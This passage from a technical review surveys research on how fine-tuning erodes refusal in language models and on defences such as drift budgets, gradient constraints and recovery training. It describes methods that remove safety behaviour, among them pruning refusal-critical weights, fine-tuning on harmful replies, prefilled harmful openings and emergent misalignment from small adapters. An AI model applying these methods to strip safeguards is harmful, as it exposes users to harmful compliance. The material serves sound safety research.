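| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
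| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the overlap scores for the two bad-advice datasets were similar to those for openly harmful data. The scores for summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths were substantially lower. The exception was the set of Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected based on their gradients. Training on this set made both models much more harmful, but its overlap score did not clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that either the variety of the Alpaca data or noise from the compression may be responsible.

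A content filter could probably catch bad medical advice but not these examples, so developers most need a warning about data like this.

A second weakness is that, for Qwen, the score matched the datasets' labels better than it matched the damage. The maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.68 from the selected Alpaca examples, yet they belonged to the group with low overlap. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, and the experiments do not compare it with length alone, so some of the separation may come from bad advice moving the weights further.

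With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original F a poor predictor, or that the bend of the fine-tuning path matters more under LoRA. They tested neither explanation. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on two of the harmless datasets also left its harmfulness unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning always weakens safety.

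The score depends on ΔW, which exists only after training, although Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance using only the training data and F. A developer can use it to predict the result of a safety test before running the test, but not to decide whether to start training. Replacing ΔW with the first gradient step would allow a forecast before training. However, if the instability condition holds, that step has almost no overlap with the sensitive directions, so the forecast would miss the danger.

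### Choosing training data under a drift budget

The quadratic cost can also help choose the training data. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start with a large pool of training examples, a small set of examples of the skill they want to improve, and a set of reference prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. They first look for the best small update:

maximise −g·Δθ, subject to ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

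Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target skill, so −g·Δθ is the predicted improvement. F comes from the reference prompts, ρ is the drift budget, and ε limits the length of the step. If a plain gradient step of length ε fits the budget, it is the best update. When both limits restrict the choice, the answer is

Δθ = −ε (F + αI)⁻¹g / ‖(F + αI)⁻¹g‖

with α chosen so that the update uses exactly the budget. The inverse divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of F by λ + α, which shrinks the components that would disturb the reference answers most. A tight budget requires a small α. As the budget loosens, α grows and the update turns back towards the plain gradient.

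Jung and colleagues illustrate this with F = diag(25, 1) and a target gradient of (−1, −1). With a step of length 0.1 and, say, α = 1, the result is:

| Update | Weight change | Predicted improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.141 | 0.065 |
| With F and α = 1 | (0.008, 0.100) | 0.107 | 0.006 |

Giving up about a quarter of the improvement removes about 91% of the disturbance. This is possible because the target gradient also has a component in the low-curvature direction. If it lay entirely along the high-curvature direction, the only way to reduce the disturbance would be to take a smaller step.

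SAFE-DRIFT then picks training examples one at a time so that their average gradient, after rescaling for the optimizer, comes close to the desired update. Mismatches in sensitive directions count for more. To reduce the computation, Jung and colleagues keep only the 64 to 512 most sensitive directions of F, plus some others that matter for the task. The selection uses only gradients at the starting weights, apart from a short warm-up run on 3% of the pool to estimate Adam's scaling. It therefore happens before the main training, unlike the calculation of the overlap score.

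The budget ρ limits the KL divergence, which in turn limits how much more likely bad answers can become. On average over the reference prompts, the probability of any chosen kind of bad answer can rise by at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0002 allows a rise of at most one percentage point. This limit applies to the ideal small update, not to the trained model. The experiments also used very different budgets. In the programming test, ρ was 0.00001, which would allow a rise of about 0.2 points. In the medical test it was 1, which would allow a rise of 71 points and so guarantees almost nothing.

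### How well the budget worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2-7B models in four settings, using LoRA and selecting 5% to 25% of the pool. They compared it with random selection, with LESS (which picks examples whose gradients resemble the target gradient), and with two other methods. The changes from the starting model, in points and averaged over three seeds, included:

| Measure | SAFE-DRIFT | LESS | Random |
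|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (trained) | +13.2 | +11.6 | +13.6 |
| Stereotype score (protected) | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Medical questions (trained) | +1.5 | +2.1 | +3.3 |
| Truthfulness (protected) | −3.8 | −6.2 | −6.9 |
| Emotional support (trained) | +3.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 |
| School maths (protected) | +8.4 | +7.2 | +6.4 |
| Following instructions (trained) | +4.1 | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| General knowledge (protected) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

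The expected trade-off was clearest in the medical setting, where truthfulness fell less but the model learned less medicine. In the programming setting, the stereotype score barely changed on average, but it varied by about 0.7 points between seeds, so the advantage over random selection may be due to chance.

In the emotional-support setting, the protected maths score changed more under SAFE-DRIFT than under any other method. The change was an improvement, but SAFE-DRIFT is supposed to keep the model's answers on the reference prompts the same. In a related comparison, its measured KL divergence on reference text was also slightly higher than that of the other methods (0.39 against 0.32 to 0.37).

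Jung and colleagues also checked whether the Fisher cost predicts the measured KL divergence. When they varied the method's hyperparameters, including the budget, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 in the medical setting and 0.67 in the emotional-support setting. The prediction was less reliable when they compared different ways of selecting data. When they repeated the programming test on five models, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest Fisher cost on all five but the lowest measured divergence on only two, one of them a tie.

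On OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT's Fisher cost was about 21 times lower than that of LESS, but its measured divergence was about 30% higher (0.0127 against 0.0098). Half the Fisher cost should approximate the divergence, but it was more than 100,000 times smaller than the measured value. The calculation leaves out the less sensitive directions of F and all terms beyond the quadratic approximation, and the experiments do not show which omission matters more. Like Nadaf's first-order forecast, the Fisher cost was useful for ranking rather than for predicting size, but here the ranking was correct only for some comparisons.

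Simpler ways to preserve behaviour gave mixed results against it. One is to mix reference examples into the training data. In the programming setting, this produced gains of at most 5.2 points and more drift than SAFE-DRIFT. Another is to add a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model during training. In the medical setting, combining this penalty with a method that selects varied examples worked considerably better:

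| Method | Gain on medical questions | Change on reference tests | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.0 |
| Varied examples with a KL penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.5 |

The penalty measures the actual drift throughout training and can correct it, while SAFE-DRIFT relies on an estimate from the starting weights. A developer who can change the training procedure may therefore get more protection from the penalty. Selecting data is still possible when the developer controls only the dataset, for example when using a company's fine-tuning service.

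None of the four settings protected refusal. Jung and colleagues warn that the cost can underestimate drift in any behaviour the reference prompts do not cover. To protect refusal, a developer would have to include harmful requests among those prompts, but nobody has yet shown that a budget based on them would keep the harmful compliance rate down.

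## What low-rank weight updates reveal

SAFE-DRIFT starts from a behaviour's curvature and works towards an update. Other researchers start from finished updates and decompose them to look for directions that several of them share. If refusal depended on a few known directions in the weights, a developer could prevent later training from changing the weights along them.

### Splitting an update into ranked directions

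Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight change as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The pieces are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and a rank-r LoRA update has at most r of them.

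A weight update with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its two directions have strengths 3 and 1. The update's energy is the sum of the squares of these strengths, which equals the sum of the squares of its four entries. Here the energy is 10, and the first direction accounts for 90% of it. Energy measures the size of a weight change but doesn't measure its effect on behaviour.

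To compare two updates, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, take the k leading output directions of one and the m leading directions of the other, in a space of d dimensions:

overlap = Σ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / min(k, m)

expected overlap by chance = max(k, m) / d

The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, suppose one plane in four dimensions is spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The squared dot products add up to 1.36, and dividing by the planes' dimension, 2, gives an overlap of 0.68. Two random planes in four dimensions have an average overlap of 0.5, so 0.68 is only a little above chance. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the average would be about 0.0005, and 0.68 would be far above chance. The measure ignores signs, so an update that exactly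 reversed safety training would have an overlap of 1 with the original safety update.

*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that many different pairs of LoRA matrices B and A give the same product BA. Swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A doesn't change the model, but it can reduce the cosine similarity between the old B and the new one to zero. Comparisons of LoRA updates should therefore use the product or the subspaces the matrices span.

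Training the same model on the same task with different random seeds produces weight updates that agree only partly. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), the average cosine between whole updates from such runs was 0.424. For updates to different pretrained models, it was 0.0013, against about 0.0002 by chance. According to the paper, a low cosine doesn't show that two updates act independently.

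### Is there a safety region in the weights?

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores each weight in two Llama-2 chat models by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. It computes one set of scores for refusals of harmful requests and another for ordinary instructions, then picks the weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary instructions.

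Wei and colleagues raised the 7B model's compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90% by setting fewer than 3% of its weights to zero. Its average accuracy on six standard tests was 58% before the change and stayed above 50% after it. They also found that removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 output directions in each matrix greatly weakened refusal. In one case, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests while its accuracy remained at 58%. Because they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, they needed the accuracy check to rule out a model that was producing nonsense.

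Wei and colleagues had to spare the weights that ordinary tasks need in order to preserve accuracy. When they removed the top-scoring refusal weights without this step, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important direction for refusal reduced it to 38%.

They then tried the obvious defence. They froze the weights most important for refusal and fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless Alpaca examples:

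| Weights frozen | Compliance after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The removal experiment shows that refusal in the finished Llama-2 models needs a small set of weights. It doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing those weights, and the freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning can weaken it by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

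Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in the weight updates of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They computed the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version, and the change in weights from fine-tuning the base model only on safe replies. Several proposed defences treat the leading directions of such differences as a safety subspace.

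In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on either maths or harmful replies, and only the part of each update inside the candidate safety subspace was kept. A subspace specific to safety should hold a larger share of the harmful update's energy than of the maths update's, but the shares were about the same. The part inside the leading directions was unusually effective in both cases. It improved maths more than a random part with the same energy did, and it also made models more harmful.

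A harder test used training data that was 80% maths and 20% harmful replies. The table gives results for three Qwen2.5 models after keeping only the part of the update that lies in a quarter of the directions. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Before | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths accuracy | 47% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
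| 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2.16 |
| 3B, maths accuracy | 61% | 64% | 63% | 73% |
| 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| 7B, maths accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.96 |

The leading quarter of directions accounted for almost half of the maths gain and about a sixth of the added harm in the smallest model, but a seventh of the maths gain and about two fifths of the harm in the largest. The 7B result doesn't rule out a partial safety signal, but these shares vary too much between models for a filter to rely on it. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the leading directions instead, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together.

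If training that adds refusal and training that destroys it both act on a dedicated safety region, their updates should overlap most. In a direct comparison, every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. For the models trained only on safe replies, the maths and safety updates overlapped most.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues ranked directions by their effect on a layer's outputs and excluded those that ordinary tasks need, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues ranked them by the size of the weight change and excluded none. When Wei and colleagues skipped the exclusion, they too damaged general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues give good evidence against using the leading directions of an alignment update as a safety filter, but their conclusion that no linear safety subspace exists goes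 beyond the candidates they tested.

Two papers study adding refusal with a low-rank update. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety as one more domain and trains a separate LoRA for it on safety data alone. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that this preserves reasoning because safety training needs few directions and reasoning needs many. But it found no good trade-off between safety and reasoning on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning. Even where the approach works, later fine-tuning may still use the directions that safety training used.

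### Emergent misalignment from very small updates

The smallest LoRA update has rank one, ΔW = baᵀ. For an input x, it adds (a·x)b to the layer's output, so the change is always along b and only its amount depends on the prompt. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. A rank-one update doesn't have to have broad effects, because a·x could in principle be nonzero only for medical prompts, for example. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) produced toxic and insecure outputs in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by training a LoRA in only one layer.

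An adapter this small is easy to monitor during training, but a sudden turn in its direction does not always signal the onset of misalignment. Turner and colleagues had linked the two. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeated the measurement while alternating the training data between risky and safe financial advice. The direction turned sharply at step 200 without a matching change in misalignment scores, and each phase of training had several such turns.

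Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions across independently fine-tuned models, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026). Nadaf measured this similarity at 0.90 for three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The chance formula gives 0.014, but random adapters processed in the same way scored 0.11, which is a fairer baseline because the processing itself creates some similarity.

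Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also use the same parts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of bad advice. For each model, they found the direction that separates activations on misaligned answers from those on aligned ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved its activations in that direction. (An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.)

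Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, out of 368 candidates. With random rankings, the expected number would be about 0.001. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misalignment:

| Model | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
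| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads' outputs between models. On fixed answers, another model's outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. This is good evidence that the models share a mechanism, but the test used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the medical model. A head's output also depends on changes in earlier layers, so the test doesn't show which weight changes are responsible. All three models started from the same weights, so the shared heads may be the ones the original model already used to represent character.

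Updates that share directions can't necessarily be added to predict the effect of joint training. Nadaf fine-tuned one model on bad data from four subjects and made another by adding four single-subject updates. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats and adding the updates raised it by 115.6, but training on harmless data from four subjects also raised it by 115.2. Judges rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after joint training on bad data and 1.0% after training on the harmless mixture, so measuring only the log-probability of misaligned answers would have hidden most of the difference in behaviour.

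### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also change which directions dominate a weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA, some of the singular vectors with the largest singular values had low cosine similarity to every original singular vector. The researchers called these vectors intruder dimensions and found them in LLaMA2-7B at LoRA ranks up to 256, but almost never after full fine-tuning.

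A weight update can lie entirely within the space a matrix already covers and still resemble none of the matrix's original directions. Suppose a matrix has 100 perpendicular directions, all with strengths slightly below 1, and we add a rank-one update of strength 3 along an equal mix of all 100. The new matrix's leading direction has a strength of almost 4, and its cosine with each original direction is only about 0.1.

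Intruders distort measures of overlap. If two intruders enter the top ten and displace two original directions, the overlap between the old and new top tens is at most 0.8, even if the other eight have not moved. An intruder at the top also shifts every other direction down a place, so comparing directions by rank pairs up unrelated ones. Most importantly, low overlap with the original directions doesn't make an update harmless. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the damage to general language ability and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

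Springer and colleagues suggested that new dominant directions were one reason their overlap score failed under LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured general forgetting, not refusal, so this explanation is still unconfirmed.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong an update must be to create an intruder. Each weight matrix has a threshold θ̄ that depends on its original singular values, assuming the update's directions are unrelated to the matrix's own. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the finished update, an intruder appears when someone multiplies the update by about

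s* = θ̄/σ₁

With θ̄ = 6 and σ₁ = 4, s* is 1.5, so the update as trained creates no intruder, but an update 50% stronger would. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none reaches the threshold.

Across 18 LoRA updates, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. This is no better than assigning every layer its update's median threshold, which came that close in 83% of layers. But finding that median requires measuring the thresholds, whereas computing θ̄ requires only the original weights. The formula also separated layers with intruders from layers without them, with an average AUC of 0.89.

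Because θ̄ is available before training, a developer can use it to cap the strength of each layer's update. In the most fragile model Xie and Alanwar tested, this cap reduced forgetting by 62% without hurting the trained task. They measured forgetting as worse prediction of Wikipedia text, so this result is weak evidence about refusal.

### Removing a persona from activations, gradients and weights

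Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to test whether a direction found before training can be used to prevent misalignment. To find it, Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 (4/5120) expected by chance. The model therefore had a representation of a reckless speaker, shared across subjects, before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

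Nadaf then removed this subspace or added it at different points:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Add to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | 0% with nothing added |

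Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace matters more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards.

The successful intervention also cut the model's score for the narrow task, giving bad advice, from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf judged this advice on the same alignment scale as the other answers, so anything that made the model behave better everywhere would lower the score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character.

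Two activations, p for the persona and q for something else, help explain the gradient result. Suppose a later layer's fixed weights add q to p. If an earlier layer can't change p directly, training can still raise q, which then raises p in the later layer. Removing p from the later activations blocks both routes. This fits Nadaf's finding that the weight directions derived directly from the activation subspace overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the activation runs trained seven types of matrix per layer and the gradient runs trained only two.

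Editing the weights after training failed as well. Subtracting the persona component from a finished update removed only 0.3% of the update's energy and did not reduce misalignment. A second edit removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations, but it did not erase the behaviour. When Nadaf added the persona back to the activations in increasing doses, misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. About 97% of the persona direction extracted from the edited model still lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear. A third edit, meant to separate a standing bad disposition from the ability to portray one, also failed. All three edits used weight directions derived from the activations, so other edits might still work.

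### Defences that constrain the gradient

These failures are evidence against copying weight directions from activations, but they don't rule out every constraint on the gradient. Nadaf also took directions from the finished updates of misaligned models and stopped a new fine-tune from using them. This lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same rank. However, the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much less able to play a bad character on request.

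Kitkana and Arora had more success in their digit network, where they used the gradient of the unwanted ability itself and recomputed it during training. Unlike a fixed direction copied from the activations, that gradient accounts for every route through the network. Nadaf never built an equivalent gradient for misalignment.

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, report the opposite result for refusal: constraining the weights preserved it. They compute the Fisher information, take its most sensitive directions and split the LoRA update into the part inside them, ΔW_A, and the rest. Training then minimises the task loss plus several penalties, the main one being

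λ‖F^(1/2) ΔW_A‖²

This method penalizes movement along sensitive directions, which discourages it without forbidding it, whereas SAFE-DRIFT limits the same kind of movement with a budget. Further penalties keep the rest of the update stable and limit interference between it and the sensitive part.

Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on summarisation with ordinary LoRA lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 91.3% to 71.4%. With AlignGuard-LoRA, the rate after fine-tuning was 92.3%. Das and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in drift, although by these figures the drift disappeared. They report an average loss of less than 0.4 points on a standard set of language tasks.

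It is less clear why the method works. Das and colleagues compute F from the loss on the new task, so its sensitive directions matter for summarisation but not necessarily for refusal. They report that moving along these directions lowers refusal, which is plausible given how much safety and general learning overlapped in Ponkshe and colleagues' tests. But penalising the most effective directions may protect refusal simply by weakening the whole update. Nadaf's random constraint produced over a quarter of the effect of the chosen constraint, so AlignGuard-LoRA needs a comparison with an equally strong penalty on random directions.

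The direction of the constraint also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7B model in which steering activations away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering along a random direction lowered it. One explanation is that the weights changed to offset the steering, and those changes remained when the steering stopped.

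## Safety training concentrated in the first words of a reply

Safety training may affect the start of a reply more than the rest, unlike constraints on weights and activations, which usually apply to every part alike. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. (Depth here means position in the reply, not layers in the network.) If safety training is shallow, fine-tuning can remove refusal by changing a handful of token probabilities, so a forecaster knows to check those at the start of the reply.

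The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering one factor is enough to suppress it. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, having started, finishes it with probability 0.8, giving the whole answer a probability of 0.4. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008. The model looks safe, but the harmful answer becomes likely again if anything restores the first number.

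### Evidence from token positions

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the same model's refusals of 50 other requests and found that all of them began with "I" and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

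Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such openings alone by fixing the first words of replies from base models, which have had no safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

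Base models have learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making those first words more likely.

Safety-trained models and their base models were given the same harmful answers, and their predictions for every next token were compared. The KL divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. Safety training had therefore changed the predictions for later tokens too, but the change was smaller and often too weak to stop a harmful answer that had already begun. When the first five tokens of such an answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat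 gave harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens in place it did so 57.0% of the time.

Qi and colleagues attribute this concentration to the training data. People who write example replies never start answering a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward has almost nothing to penalise. Gu and colleagues add that the usual KL penalty favours changing as few tokens as possible.

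### Why the gradient falls on early tokens

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model gives the target token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

p − 1

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target token's logit is the token's probability minus 1. This is −0.999 for a token with probability 0.001 and −0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so the gradient is almost ten times as large for the unlikely token.

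A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. Once the opening is in place, the model behaves much like its base model and gives the remaining words a much higher probability. When the model is fine-tuned on harmful answers, the first few tokens should therefore have the largest effect on the weights. That effect also depends on how strongly each logit responds to the weights, so the formula alone can't confirm this.

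Qi and colleagues measured the full gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the length of the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also moved furthest from the original model's. The harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps with 64 examples per batch amount to fewer than four passes through the data.

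Harmless data produced the same peak for a different reason. The chat model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in two task datasets, one of database queries and one of dialogue summaries, start without them. The model therefore gave the first tokens of these answers low probability. After ten steps of fine-tuning, harmful compliance had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the database queries and to 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 steps, it was only 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early steps also disturb the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions.

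A behaviour score based only on the opening of a reply should respond much more strongly to the change that removes refusal than a score averaged over the whole reply. One of the refusals they quote is 325 tokens long, so averaging over all of it would give the first five tokens only 1.5% of the weight.

### Why safety training itself is concentrated there

The p − 1 formula explains why later fine-tuning first undoes safety training in the opening words of a reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a related five-step argument to explain why safety training concentrates in those words. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue the kind of reply it has started.

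1. **Assumption.** Once a reply is far enough along, the base model is nearly certain of each next token. For any small ε, there is a position t_c after which every token in the reply has a probability above 1 − ε. This must hold for both refusals and harmful answers.
2. **Probabilities near one barely move.** Raising a token's logit by a small δ raises its probability by p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at p = 0.99. After t_c, the squares of all such derivatives add up to less than 2ε.
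3. **Their gradients are small.** If the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights has length at most C, the gradient of the token probabilities after t_c is shorter than C√(2ε).
4. **Early tokens dominate the training gradient.** The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and of preference optimization are both built from the gradients in step 3, so most of the total comes from tokens up to t_c.
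5. **The pattern persists.** One training step leaves the later tokens almost as predictable as before, so the argument applies again to the next step with a slightly larger ε. With a small enough learning rate, the later predictions end up within a chosen distance of the base model's.

The last step also needs limits on the loss gradient and on how fast the gradients of the later probabilities change. The permitted learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so the theorem covers only a fixed total movement of the weights, however long training lasts. It also gives an upper limit on the change in later tokens but no lower limit on the change in early ones.

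The assumption in step 1 is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of the assumption, because there are usually several good ways to continue ordinary text. But with ε = 0.5 the limit in step 3 is C, which holds for any set of probabilities, so the theorem doesn't really restrict later tokens at the measured values.

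The number of later tokens is another difficulty. If 300 later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the gradients on their logits have an average magnitude of 0.5 and add up to 150, while the first five tokens can contribute at most 5. Something else must make the opening dominate, and repetition is one possible cause. Nearly all refusals open with the same few words, so the gradients from those words should point the same way and add up across examples, while the gradients from later, more varied words partly cancel. Checking this would require measuring how well the gradients at each position agree across examples.

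Bach and colleagues offer a rival explanation in which the training signal weakens with position itself, because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation. This fits transformers poorly, because they process all positions in parallel during training, and the loss on a late token passes through the same number of layers as the loss on an early one. The two explanations also differ on a surprising token late in a reply, which should be hard to learn if position weakens the signal but easy to learn if predictability does.

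### Training models to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model had to refuse from the first word. The other half of the time, it was shown between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to switch to the refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with replies it had given before this training.

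| Harmful tokens already in place | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, and the model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples were enough to teach an unexpected refusal deep in a reply, so training can readily change the model's predictions at late positions when the target is surprising. Safety training is therefore probably concentrated in the first words because later words are more predictable, rather than because of their position.

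Bach and colleagues also used training to change later tokens. They penalised tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model, and report 48% to 98% fewer successful attacks. The penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that per-token divergence partly measures style.

Recovery training only partly protected the model against later fine-tuning. The model lost less of its refusal when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless tasks, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still made it comply with harmful requests, so shallowness is not the only reason refusal is fragile. The p − 1 formula suggests that this is because harmful answers contradict a refusal wherever it appears in the reply, and each contradiction produces a large gradient.

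Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained to recover from a bad start recovered less reliably when harmful text interrupted a refusal partway through. Training on such interruptions helped. These models seem to have learned to recover in particular situations rather than to recognise harmful content wherever it appears.

### Limiting change in the opening tokens

If fine-tuning removes refusal through the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified training loss that multiplies each token's gradient by

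w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If a token becomes ten times more likely, w falls to 0.02 when β is 2 but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that training could change the opening only a little.

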